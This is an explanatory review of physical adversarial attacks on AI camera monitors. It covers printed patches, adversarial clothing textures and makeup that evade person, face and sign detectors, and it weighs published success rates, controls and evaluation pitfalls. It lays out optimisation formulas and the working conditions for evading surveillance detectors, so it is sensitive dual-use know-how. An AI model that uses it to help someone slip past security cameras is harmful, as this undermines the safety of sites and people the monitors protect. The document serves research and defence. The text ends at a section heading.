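# How well AI camera monitors hold up against cheap physical evasion

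## What a camera monitor does and what it means to evade it

An AI camera monitor uses a trained model to analyze camera images and raise an alert, log an event or grant access without a person looking first. A warehouse may use one to report anyone who enters the yard at night, an airport to pick out faces on a watch list, and a carmaker to read speed limits off road signs. These models make mistakes that a human guard would not, and since about 2016 researchers have shown that people can cause some of these mistakes on purpose with items as cheap as a printed sheet, a patterned shirt, glasses frames or makeup.

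Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, call this a physical attack because it changes the scene before the camera forms its image. A digital attack alters the pixels afterwards, which requires access to the image file, whereas a physical attacker only needs to walk into view. Whether a physical attack defeats a monitor in use depends on every step between the lens and the alert.

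### From the lens to the alert

The camera produces still frames, often ten or more a second. In each frame, a detector, a model that finds objects such as people or cars, draws a box around each object and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors also draw many low-scoring boxes around things like coats on hooks and oddly lit bushes, so the system ignores any box that scores below a confidence threshold. A tracker then links the remaining boxes from frame to frame into a track, so that a man crossing the yard isn't counted as a new person in every frame. If the track lasts long enough, the system sends an alert.

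Recognizing faces takes a few more stages. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) describes a complete face recognition system set up in a corridor, with two cameras running at ten frames a second. A face detector cuts out each face, and a face recognition model turns it into a list of numbers. The system compares that list with those of people already enrolled, and the closest one counts as a match if the similarity clears a threshold. To reduce false alarms, the system raised an alert only after seven frames of recognition.

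Many installations have a guard check each alert before anyone acts on it. The guard can dismiss false alarms, but a person the model misses produces no alert, so the guard has nothing to check unless somebody also watches the raw video or goes back to the recording later.

### The same man in two jackets

Suppose a yard camera has a confidence threshold of 0.5 and a seven-frame rule (all numbers here are invented). A man in a plain jacket walks in, and the detector draws a box around him with a score of 0.92. The tracker starts a track, and seven frames later a clip of him appears on the guard's screen. The next night he wears a jacket with a computed pattern and scores 0.41. The detector still draws a box around him, but the system discards it because the score is below the threshold. No track starts, nothing is logged, and the guard gets no sign that anyone is in the yard.

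With the threshold at 0.4, the jacket would not have worked, but the monitor would have sent more false alerts about bushes. Because the threshold affects the results so much, *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) reports success averaged over nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9.

Real scores also change as people turn and pass behind things. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as other people hide him. A tracker that keeps only boxes scoring above 0.5 loses him. The paper's tracker also keeps a low-scoring box if it lies where an existing track is predicted to be, so it could keep following the man with the pattern if he had scored 0.92 for a few frames before the pattern came into view. But it starts new tracks only from high scores, so it would not track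 a man who scores 0.41 from his first frame onward.

### Hiding, posing as someone else, and other aims

Evasion means not being detected or not being recognised; the second is known as dodging in research on face recognition. Impersonation means being recognised as a particular other person. Suppose a face recognition system requires a similarity score of 0.60 for a match. A woman on the watch list normally scores 0.71 against her own photograph, but certain glasses lower her score to 0.48, so she evades recognition. To impersonate a colleague, she would need glasses that raise her score against the colleague's photograph above 0.60. This is harder because she has to resemble one particular face, not just look different from her own photograph. Evasion is enough to get past a watch-list camera, but getting through a door that unlocks only for recognised faces requires impersonation.

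An attacker can also make a false object appear, such as a stop sign where there is none. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) point out that commercial sign readers keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that creates a false sign therefore has to work only once, while one that hides a real sign has to work at every moment when the camera could detect it.

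Disabling the camera is different from evading the monitor. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) separates attacks that slip past a system while it keeps working normally from attacks that stop it working for its legitimate users. Painting over the lens is the second kind. It defeats any model, but an attentive operator will notice the black picture, whereas a successful evasion leaves a normal picture of the yard.

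Definitions of "evasion" vary. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term for any altered input that makes a deployed model err, including impersonation. A narrower sense is more useful for camera monitors.

### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack has its intended effect, so it depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Much of the research treats each frame as a trial. *VFACamou* (2026), a paper on camouflage clothing, still divides the number of frames in which the detector misses the person by the total number of frames in the video.

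Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people in patterned clothing each walk past a camera three times, and that each walk lasts 100 frames. The detector misses them in 2,700 of the 3,000 frames. The other 300 frames are spread over 18 of the 30 walks, with enough in each to set off an alert. One person goes undetected on all three walks, and each of the other nine goes undetected on one.

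| What counts as a trial | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 2,700 of 3,000 | 90% |
| One walk past the camera | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| One person, who must stay unseen on every walk | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| One person, who must get past unseen at least once | 10 of 10 | 100% |

Each of these rates is correct, but they matter to different people. A burglar who will come once cares about the 40%, while someone who has to pass the same camera every day cares about the 10%. An operator whose opponents can keep trying at little risk should worry about the 100%.

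The gap between evading detection in single frames and evading it for a whole clip is just as wide in real tests. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) reports 200 video clips of people in printed garments. On average, the detector missed the wearer in 86.2% of a clip's frames, but it missed the wearer throughout only 39.6% of the clips. For a variant of the clothing designed one frame at a time, the figures were 71.3% of frames and 4.2% of clips. If misses were independent across frames, a person missed in 86.2% of frames would go undetected for thirty frames in a row only about 1% of the time. In practice, misses cluster because a pattern that works from one angle keeps working until the wearer turns, so the per-clip rate has to be measured directly rather than calculated from the per-frame rate.

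Frame counts can also overstate evasion. In the corridor test of Guetta and colleagues, twenty participants first walked through without makeup, and the system recognised them in only 47.57% of the frames in which it had found a face. It still identified all twenty, because recognising a person in seven frames was enough.

### Misses that nobody caused

Camera monitors miss many people who aren't trying to hide, for instance because the yard is dark or the person is far away or half behind a pillar. Evasion is a miss that someone causes on purpose and can hope to repeat. NIST rightly leaves ordinary misses out of its account of attacks, because the two need different remedies. A floodlight helps with darkness but may do nothing about a jacket worn to evade detection. A single missed frame isn't enough to tell whether a miss was ordinary or deliberate.

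Tests on stop signs show how easily a detector's ordinary misses can be mistaken for the effect of an attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed signs from the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4. One older detector found an unaltered sign in every frame up to 10 metres away, in 71.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, in 31.3% between 15 and 20, and in none beyond that. Averaged over all nine distance bands, it missed the plain sign 66.4% of the time. It missed the sign 71.2% of the time when the sign carried an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a model err, so the patch accounts for only about five percentage points of the miss rate. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the patched sign slightly more often than the plain one.

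An attack success rate is little evidence of a pattern's effect without a baseline or a control. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses a formula that counts only the objects the model found before the attack. A control object, which is plain but has the same size and position, separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of a body or face. Guetta and colleagues ran a similar control with randomly applied makeup, which alone reduced recognition from 47.57% to 33.73% of frames.

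### Where the worry came from

Attacks on machine learning systems predate today's image models. Biggio and Roli trace them to work on spam filters in 2004, and NIST traces them to a 1988 theoretical paper. The worry about cameras dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that very small computed changes to a photograph, hard for a person to see, could make a network label it an ostrich. They called such images adversarial examples. In tests on handwritten digits, computed changes fooled the network every time, while far heavier random noise, which made the digits hardly readable, still left about half of them correctly classified. Biggio, Corona and colleagues independently arrived at a similar method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that went online in 2017. The problem persists, and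 theorists were still publishing on it in February 2026, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that images computed to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different pictures. This finding matters more for cameras on walls, because it means an attacker might not need to see inside the target network. The effect varied widely, though. In their tests on handwritten digits, images that always fooled one network caused error rates from 2% to 87% in another.

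### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's internals and can use them directly to compute a pattern that evades it. NIST describes this as a worst-case test. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the internals, as is usually true of someone facing a commercial camera. Anything in between is called grey-box. Biggio and Roli insist that even a black-box attacker knows something about the system, for example that it looks for people and works from pixels.

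Such an attacker has two options. One is to try things on the target and watch the response. This is easy against an online service that returns a score for every uploaded picture, but much harder at a guarded gate, where the attacker has to walk up to the camera for each trial and a failed one may bring out the guard. The other is to use a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect and uses in place of the unknown target, and hope that what fools the surrogate also fools the target. Guetta and colleagues did this, designing the makeup on one face recognition model and testing it on another.

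### Four steps from the laboratory to a real failure

A pattern that fools a model on image files in a laboratory must keep working through four more steps to defeat a monitor in use.

1. Printing and photographing. Ink, cloth, distance, angle and light all change the pattern before the model receives it, and so does the camera. Digital-to-physical transfer is the question whether the attack still works afterwards.

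2. A model the attacker has not seen. A surrogate may or may not resemble the target closely enough, and cross-model transfer measures how much of the effect carries over.

3. The complete system around the model. Thresholds, trackers and alert rules can absorb a great many wrong frames, so an attack needs system-level success: the system fails at its task, and not only the model on single frames. In the 2023 stop-sign study, Wang and colleagues tested five attacks that averaged about 45% success by frame, and in simulated driving none of them made the car run a stop line.

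4. The choices of real evaders. Somebody has to prefer the pattern to a hood, a mask or another way in, and has to wear it on the day. Some of these people will also be adaptive adversaries, who learn how the monitor or its defence works and change tactics in response.

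## From digital image to printed object

A pattern that fools a model on an image file may stop working once someone prints it and carries it past a camera. Its colours are no longer exact, and in the camera's frames it is smaller, tilted, partly in shadow and slightly blurred, with its appearance changing from frame to frame. Attackers therefore compute a pattern that works on average over many views, even if a different one would work better in any single view.

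### Computing a pattern for many views

The usual method is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). A program pastes a draft pattern into many photographs, each time at a different simulated distance, angle and brightness, and measures how wrong the model is on average. It then changes the pattern slightly so that the average error rises, and repeats this many times. With two extra terms that many attacks add for the sake of printing, the goal is:

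$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T}\big[J(f(A(p,x,t)),\,y)\big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(p)-\beta\,\mathrm{NPS}(p)$$

Here *p* is the pattern, *p̂* is the best pattern, *x* is a photograph from a collection *X*, *y* is the correct answer (say, "there is a person here"), and *t* is one set of viewing conditions from a range *T* that the attacker chooses. The function *A* places the pattern in the photograph under those conditions, *f* is the model, and *J* is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over these photographs and conditions, and the weights *α* and *β* set how much the last two terms count.

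Suppose one pattern causes an error of 0.9 from straight ahead but only 0.1 from the left and right, while another causes 0.6 from all three directions (invented numbers). The first works better against a single photograph taken from straight ahead, but the computation selects the second because its average error is higher, at 0.6 compared with 0.37.

Total variation (TV) adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, so subtracting it favours smooth patterns. Smoothness matters because a camera is unlikely to capture an extreme difference between two adjacent pixels, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022). The non-printability score (NPS) measures how far the pattern's colours are from those a printer can produce.

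Athalye and colleagues found that the wider the range of views and conditions an attack has to cover, the more the attacker generally has to change the object, which helps explain why physical patterns are so often loud. The method also guarantees nothing outside the chosen range. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that a patch is fixed once printed, but its effect still depends on the camera's path, the target's pose and the surroundings. A good average result in the computation is therefore weak evidence of how the patch will perform in one particular yard.

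### What each stage removes

Printing is the first step that alters the image, because ink cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that on average 99.34% of pixels differed between three digital patches and their printed versions. This figure counts every pixel that changed at all, and the same paper lists a difference of 71.78% between photographs of one scene taken 30 seconds apart under constant conditions. The number of changed pixels is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will still err. Colour errors also vary from one print to the next, so Athalye and colleagues included random colour errors in the range *T*.

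An attacker usually computes a patch as a flat image and then puts it on an object. Wang, Yao and colleagues note that the patch no longer matches the computation if the object's surface isn't flat. Cloth is harder still, because folds hide part of the pattern and tilt the rest, and they change with every step the wearer takes.

Bright light can completely cancel the effect of a printed pattern. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) put a printed patch in an indoor scene, fixed the camera's exposure and turned up the lamp. Once the bright areas washed out to white, the detector did as well as with no patch. Dimming the lamp made little difference.

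A camera captures less detail from a printed patch as distance increases. A patch 30 cm wide that covers 120 pixels of the frame's width at three metres covers only 30 at twelve metres, where each pixel averages over a centimetre of the pattern and finer detail is lost. A fine pattern may therefore work only close up, while a coarse one may work better from further away.

Lens blur, sensor noise and compression also degrade fine detail. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) took altered pictures that a classifier got wrong, applied blur, noise, JPEG compression or a change in brightness or contrast, one at a time, and counted how many the classifier then got right. Changing the brightness or contrast corrected fewer than 5% of the pictures for two of the three attack methods and fewer than 20% for the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression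 corrected far more, up to 80 or 90% for attacks that build up the change in many small steps.

Finally, the camera's own processor corrects colours, suppresses noise and sharpens edges, and each make does this differently. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which differences between cameras strongly affected how stable an attack was. A pattern that works when tested on a phone may therefore fail on a surveillance camera.

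### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

Before 2016, nobody knew whether the tiny changes that fool neural networks on image files would still work once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues tested this without doing anything to help the changes survive. They printed plain and altered photographs side by side on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone held roughly straight in front of them, cropped out each picture and gave it to a classifier, a model that assigns one label to a whole picture.

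Many altered images still fooled the classifier after being printed and photographed, but the attack that worked best on files was one of the weakest on paper. With a crude one-step method, the classifier was right on 36.3% of the altered files and 36.4% of their photographs, so printing did not weaken the attack. Printing did weaken a finer method, whose changes were tuned to exact pixel values. That method cut accuracy to 1.0% on files but only to 60.0% on photographs, not far below the 71.1% for photographs of unaltered images.

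In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that photographing a sheet of paper with a phone held still is too easy a test. As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera captures the sign from many distances and slightly different angles. If an altered sign fools the detector at only some of them, a majority vote over the frames will still identify the sign correctly. They printed plain and altered stop signs and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The alteration that had the most effect at the shorter distance had almost none at the longer one. They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. On one run, the detector misidentified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others.

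Lu and colleagues had good evidence that the attacks of the day failed, but those attacks were computed for a single view. The evidence could not show that an attack computed for many views would also fail, which they acknowledged was the open question.

Athalye and colleagues responded to Lu's argument by 3D-printing a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a classifier label it a rifle, and a baseball meant to be labelled an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each object from all around. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of its photographs, some other wrong object in 16%, and a turtle in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59%, some other wrong object in 31%, and a baseball in 10%. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time, so the changes in angle did not protect it from the altered ones. The response was weaker on distance, which was central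 to Lu's argument, because the computation used to design the patterns covered every rotation of the object but its longest camera distance was only a fifth greater than its shortest.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed patterns to make a classifier misread stop signs. They computed the patterns using real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light as well as simulated conditions, because simulation can miss physical effects. They tested the results from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, and then from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 miles an hour. A position counted as a success only if the classifier read a plain sign correctly from there. With black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier identified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign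 from all 15 positions and in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. A poster covering the whole sign worked in every frame.

Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors on the videos and reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Their explanation was that Eykholt's team had cropped each sign by hand before classifying it. Cropping and resizing makes distant and near signs look much alike, which removes most of the variation the attack was supposed to survive. A detector has to locate the sign, and its boxes are never quite accurate, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place within the box each time.

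The criticism was fair, and Eykholt and colleagues' own figures suggest how much it matters. When they cropped the images more loosely and at random, the stickers produced the intended wrong sign about 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on another, down from 100% and 80% in the tests from fixed positions. The classifiers still misread the sign at least 90% of the time.

In December 2017, Brown, Mané and colleagues made the attack portable in *Adversarial Patch*. They used expectation over transformation to compute a round sticker that works beside any object, against any background. In their demonstration, a classifier was 97% confident that a table held a banana. After they laid the sticker next to the banana, it was 99% confident that it saw a toaster. They showed this in a single scene, on a model they had used to compute the sticker. The printed sticker also had some effect on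 a phone app they had not used to compute it, but only when the sticker filled a large part of the picture.

That same month, the sceptics Lu, Sibai and Fabry disproved their own remaining doubt in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They built physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, though the changes had to be large. The stop-sign team then acknowledged in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) that its earlier stickers were not enough to fool a detector, and presented stronger ones that made it overlook a sign or report one that wasn't there.

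Lu and colleagues were thus right about the attacks they tested, but wrong to suspect that better ones might not exist. These experiments did not refute their argument about voting over frames, because none had a car act on the model's output. Later tests on commercial cars examined that argument.

### The same patches on screen and on paper

The dispute showed that printed attacks can work, but not how much effectiveness an attack typically loses when printed. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) measured this by testing the same 60 patches digitally and in print. The patches make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. The team first inserted them digitally into photographs, then printed them on card and gave them to 20 volunteers, who took 1,011 phone pictures of them in public places, indoors and out. The table shows how often the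 patches fooled each of three detectors, counting only patches computed for that detector.

| Detector | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The patches lost between half and nine tenths of their effect when printed and photographed. Part of this loss came from their smaller size, since the photographed patches typically filled about 2% of the image, compared with 5 to 25% for the digital ones, and larger patches worked better. The card was also bent in about a quarter of the photographs. These combined conditions are arguably the right test for a real camera, because people stand far away and card bends, but they don't isolate the loss from printing.

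Schack and colleagues controlled the conditions much more tightly, using one fixed scene of household objects, a webcam and an adjustable lamp. They matched the size and angle of the patch on screen and on paper, and both versions followed the same trends, with the digital patch somewhat stronger. But the printed patch stopped working under blue and violet light, while tinting the image digitally had only a slight effect on the digital patch.

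Their headline figure, a discrepancy of up to 64%, comes from one colour of light, after the team had trained a small network to find the digital colour settings that best imitated the lamp. The detector's overall score for finding the objects was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the imitation, a difference of about 64% of the larger score. The figure measures how badly a simulation can mispredict a printed patch in an awkward case, not how much success patches lose when printed.

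An attack can also work better in print than as a digital image. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated Kurakin's experiment with a newer phone. Ordinary digital attacks failed after printing. Attacks whose computation included the whole process of printing and photographing performed poorly on image files, but in many cases reduced the classifier's accuracy on photographs to zero. A defender who tests only image files could miss such an attack.

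The most recent measurement is inconclusive. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tested printed patches against cameras that look almost straight down. The attack's success rate was 12.1% in simulation, and the physical trials could establish only that the rate for printed patches was no higher than 13.3%. The paper concludes that its physical sample was too small to reveal a gap, although two earlier studies both make one more plausible. Ten years after the first tests with photographed printouts, there is still no general discount for converting a digital success rate into a physical one, because size, light and the way the attacker computed the pattern all affect the result.

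### Why a test needs a control object

To find out what a pattern adds, a test has to subtract both the ordinary misses and those due to covering something up. The 2017 photographs of printed stop signs by Lu and colleagues allow the first subtraction, because they include plain signs of the same size. For the alteration that worked best close up, the results were:

| Distance | Plain sign missed | Altered sign missed | Difference |
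|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 35% | 71% | 36 points |
| 1.5 m | 72% | 73% | 1 point |

Of the signs the detector would otherwise have found, the alteration hid about 55% at half a metre but only about 4% at 1.5 metres. The detector missed altered signs about equally often at both distances, but at 1.5 metres it found few of the plain signs either. The attack therefore had fewer signs to hide at that distance, but this doesn't explain its weaker effect, because the percentages already exclude signs the detector would have missed anyway.

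A plain sign is the right control here because the alteration spread over the sign without covering anything else. A patch that hides part of an object needs a blank card as a control instead. Schack and colleagues did not include one in their tests. When they put a printed square 7 cm wide over part of a cup, the detector's confidence in the cup fell from 0.78 to 0, and for a bottle it fell from 0.67 to 0. Without the blank card, it is unclear whether the pattern caused these drops or whether any piece of paper in front of a small object would have done the same.

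Another of their tests partly separates the effect of the pattern from that of covering the object. They rotated the square in its own plane, which hides roughly as much of the object but spoils the pattern. With the square turned by 60 degrees in one direction, confidence in the cup returned to 0.69, so covering can explain a drop of only about 0.09, and the pattern must account for most of the rest. Confidence in the bottle stayed at 0. Either the pattern still worked on the bottle when turned or the paper alone was enough to hide it, and we can't tell which without a test using a blank square.

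The APRICOT results raise a similar doubt. Braunegg and colleagues noticed that detectors often reported square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, so some detections in the "any object" columns may come from the patch's shape rather than its printed pattern. The columns for the intended object are safer evidence, since detectors are unlikely to mistake a blank square for a suitcase or a cat.

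Some researchers have included a control from the start. Brown and colleagues compared their toaster sticker with an ordinary picture of a toaster, which did much worse at the same size. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) tested random patches alongside the computed ones.

The control also shows an operator what kind of problem to fix. If a blank board hides a person almost as well as a patterned one, training the detector to resist computed patterns will not help much, and anyone with a sheet of cardboard can evade it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) similarly points out that putting a bag over a stop sign takes far less skill than computing stickers for it. Tests of defences also need the control. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals* warns that without one, a defence will get credit for suppressing an effect that came partly from the presence of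 an object.

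## Clothing and printed patches against person detectors

To get past a yard camera, an intruder has to keep the detector from finding a person, which is harder than making a classifier label a turtle as a rifle. A classifier gives one answer per picture, so the attacker has to change only that answer, but a detector checks thousands of overlapping boxes and can find the person in any of them.

### Why one missed box is not enough

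Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* why detectors are hard to fool. A detector scores candidate boxes of several shapes and sizes at every point of a grid laid over the picture, and hundreds or thousands of them may overlap the same person. To avoid reporting that person many times, it keeps the highest-scoring box and discards others that overlap it heavily, a step called non-maximum suppression. If an attack lowers only the best box's score, the next best takes its place.

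Suppose three boxes around a man score 0.92, 0.88 and 0.81, and the confidence threshold is 0.5 (invented numbers). The detector reports only the highest-scoring box. A pattern that cuts that box's score to 0.20 doesn't hide him, because the detector then reports the box that scored 0.88. He goes undetected only if all three scores fall below 0.5.

The attack therefore has to push down every box at once. Wu and colleagues search for the pattern *P* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

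$$L(P)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,I}\sum_i \max\{S_i(R_\theta(I,P))+1,\;0\}^2$$

The function *R* pastes the pattern onto the people in a photograph *I*, with random changes *θ* in position, size and light. The score of the *i*-th box is *S<sub>i</sub>*, and any score above zero counts as a detection. A box that scores 2 adds 9 to the sum, a box at 0 adds 1, and a box at −1 or below adds nothing. The computation therefore focuses on the most confident boxes and ignores those already well below the detection threshold.

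Printed patterns are also harder to use on people than on road signs. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) point out in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* that people differ in clothes, size and pose, look different from behind, and have no fixed spot for a pattern. A patterned shirt leaves the face, hands and legs in view, whereas a pattern can cover a whole stop sign. *VFACamou* likewise notes that attacks designed for rigid objects work poorly on people.

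### From a held-up board to a T-shirt

Thys and colleagues tested a printed square, about 40 cm wide, that a person holds in front of their body. They designed its pattern to fool YOLOv2, a popular single-pass detector at the time. When they pasted the square onto people in a standard set of pedestrian photographs, YOLOv2 found only 26% of the people it had found before. With a square of random noise, it found 87%. Covering part of the body explains a loss of 13 percentage points, and the pattern explains another 61.

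They also filmed people holding the printed board and judged that it worked quite well if the person held it in the right position. They did not count successes, so there is no physical rate to compare with the digital one.

A patch printed on a shirt leaves the hands free, but creases in the cloth distort it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) printed the pattern of Thys and colleagues on a shirt for *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, and YOLOv2 failed to detect the wearer in only 18% of frames. To find out how cloth moves, they filmed people walking in checkerboard shirts, tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame, and included the same distortions when computing a new pattern.

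They tested the new shirts in 24 phone videos (928 frames) in which two or three people walked together and one of them wore the shirt. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 57% of frames, compared with 74% in digital tests. Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies what is in them, missed the wearer in 47% of frames, compared with 61% in digital tests. Both attacks lost about a quarter of their effect when printed, far less than the patches that Braunegg and colleagues photographed in public places. A shirt designed without accounting for creases in the cloth evaded YOLOv2 in only 37% of frames.

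The averages don't show how narrow the shirt's working range was. It worked well up to 4 metres from the camera and 20 degrees to the side. At 30 degrees, part of the pattern turned out of view and success dropped sharply. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. When the wearer sat down, success fell to 32%. Movement also reduced success in *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), where printed clothes evaded YOLOv2 in up to 100% of cases when the wearer stood still and 77% when they moved.

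Xu and colleagues did not test a shirt with a meaningless print, but the 2019 pattern is a fair substitute. It was just as loud and had an 18% success rate, so a loud print alone probably accounts for no more than that. Both detectors found people in normal clothing more than 97% of the time.

### How much of the effect is only covering

Wu and colleagues pasted both plain grey rectangles and computed patterns onto people, which let them measure the effect of covering directly. The table gives each detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses people or draws false boxes.

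| What covers the body | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey rectangle | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| Pattern computed for that detector | 10.7 | 23.5 |

The grey rectangle alone causes about 30% of the total drop for YOLOv2 and more than half for Faster R-CNN. A study without such a control could overstate the pattern's effect on Faster R-CNN by a factor of two.

The same team took 630 photographs of people with and without printed posters at 15 places. One poster was the YOLOv2 pattern held upside down, which kept the same colours, size and shapes. It hid people poorly, which is good evidence that the detector responds to the particular arrangement and not to any busy picture of that kind. For the shirts, the team took 360 photographs of one person at ten places, from the front and back and at two distances. The best sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about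 half the time and did much worse against other detectors. The team compared the shirts only with the same person not wearing an attack pattern, so we don't know how much of the effect would come from any unusual shirt.

They counted a full success only when the detector drew no box on the person, and a partial success when a box covered less than half of the person. Detectors often drew several boxes around parts of a person in a patterned shirt. A box around a pair of legs would set off an intruder alarm just as a box around the whole person would. Several later studies nevertheless count a frame as a success whenever no box matches the person's outline closely enough, so some of their successes would still have raised an alert.

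### Textures that repeat

A single pattern on the chest fails when the wearer turns, because the camera then sees only part of it. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* describes a texture that repeats across the whole garment, computed so that any piece of it can affect the detector. The researchers filmed three people wearing the clothes, indoors and outdoors, as they turned slowly in place 2 metres from a camera 1.38 metres above the ground. They used 192 frames for each garment.

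This test had a proper control, a garment with a repeating pattern of random colours. Averaged over the nine thresholds, T-shirts with patterns computed for YOLOv2 evaded it in 74% of frames, and those computed for Faster R-CNN evaded that detector in 93%. The control garment evaded them in 9% and 0% of frames, respectively. Success against YOLOv2 was close to 100% from the front and back but lower from the side, where less cloth is visible. The amount of cloth also mattered between types of garment, with a dress reaching 89% and a skirt only 29%.

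The YOLOv2 T-shirt still worked less well at a distance, with its success rate falling from 79% at 1.6 metres to 26% at 7 metres. In the YOLOv3 test, the wearers appeared larger than most of the people the pattern had been computed to hide, so the team halved the size of the frames before giving them to the detector. The 70% success rate depends on this resizing. Someone in front of another person's camera cannot resize its frames and would have to stand at the right distance instead.

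People easily notice such textures, so Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) designed clothes that look like ordinary camouflage and evade detectors from several angles (*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*). In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) built their camouflage from small tiles and tested it on a three-dimensional model of a person in simulated sun, rain, dusk and night.

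In their digital comparison on YOLOv5, a detector from 2020, the 2019 patch hid the person in 12.6% of images, about the same as randomly generated camouflage (12.8%). Repeating the 2019 pattern across the whole outfit raised the rate to 62.1%, and the new tiles reached 97.5%. Much of the progress since 2019 thus comes from covering more of the body, although covering it with a random pattern achieves very little.

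The random camouflage is just as useful for judging distance:

| Simulated distance | New tiles | 2023 camouflage | Random camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 65.2% | 16.8% |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 42.0% | 30.1% |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

At 9 metres, the detector missed people in the 2023 camouflage slightly less often than people in random camouflage, so the 2023 pattern had no visible effect at that distance. The new tiles still had an effect, but the 60.8% includes people the detector would have missed anyway. Excluding them, the tiles hid about 95% of people at 3 metres and 42% at 9 metres. In the physical test, the tiles' success rate exceeded 90% at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

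### A new patch tested at arm's length

Some current research still uses a single patch. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* that earlier patches attacked only the confidence scores, so the detector's other stages could compensate. Their patch targets the scores, the box positions and the step that discards overlapping boxes. In tests on image files, it cut YOLOv2's average precision from 100 to 0.89, compared with 5.66 for the 2019 patch. Faster R-CNN held up better; its average precision was 28.40 with the new patch and 39.41 with the old one.

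In the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 cm square while standing 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres from the camera, either facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side. Each of the nine positions had 20 trials. The patch worked better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres, and best when the wearer faced the camera.

Yan and colleagues call 1.5 metres a typical far range for surveillance, but that seems too short for a camera on a wall or a pole. To look as large to the same camera at 6 metres, the patch would have to be 96 cm wide, which is wider than most people. With only 20 trials, a patch that succeeds 18 times could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, and the range is wider still if the same few volunteers did all the trials. Yan and colleagues compare wearing the patch with wearing no patch, so some of the effect may come from covering part of the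 chest. They do not name the detector used in the physical trials.

### Clothes for two kinds of camera

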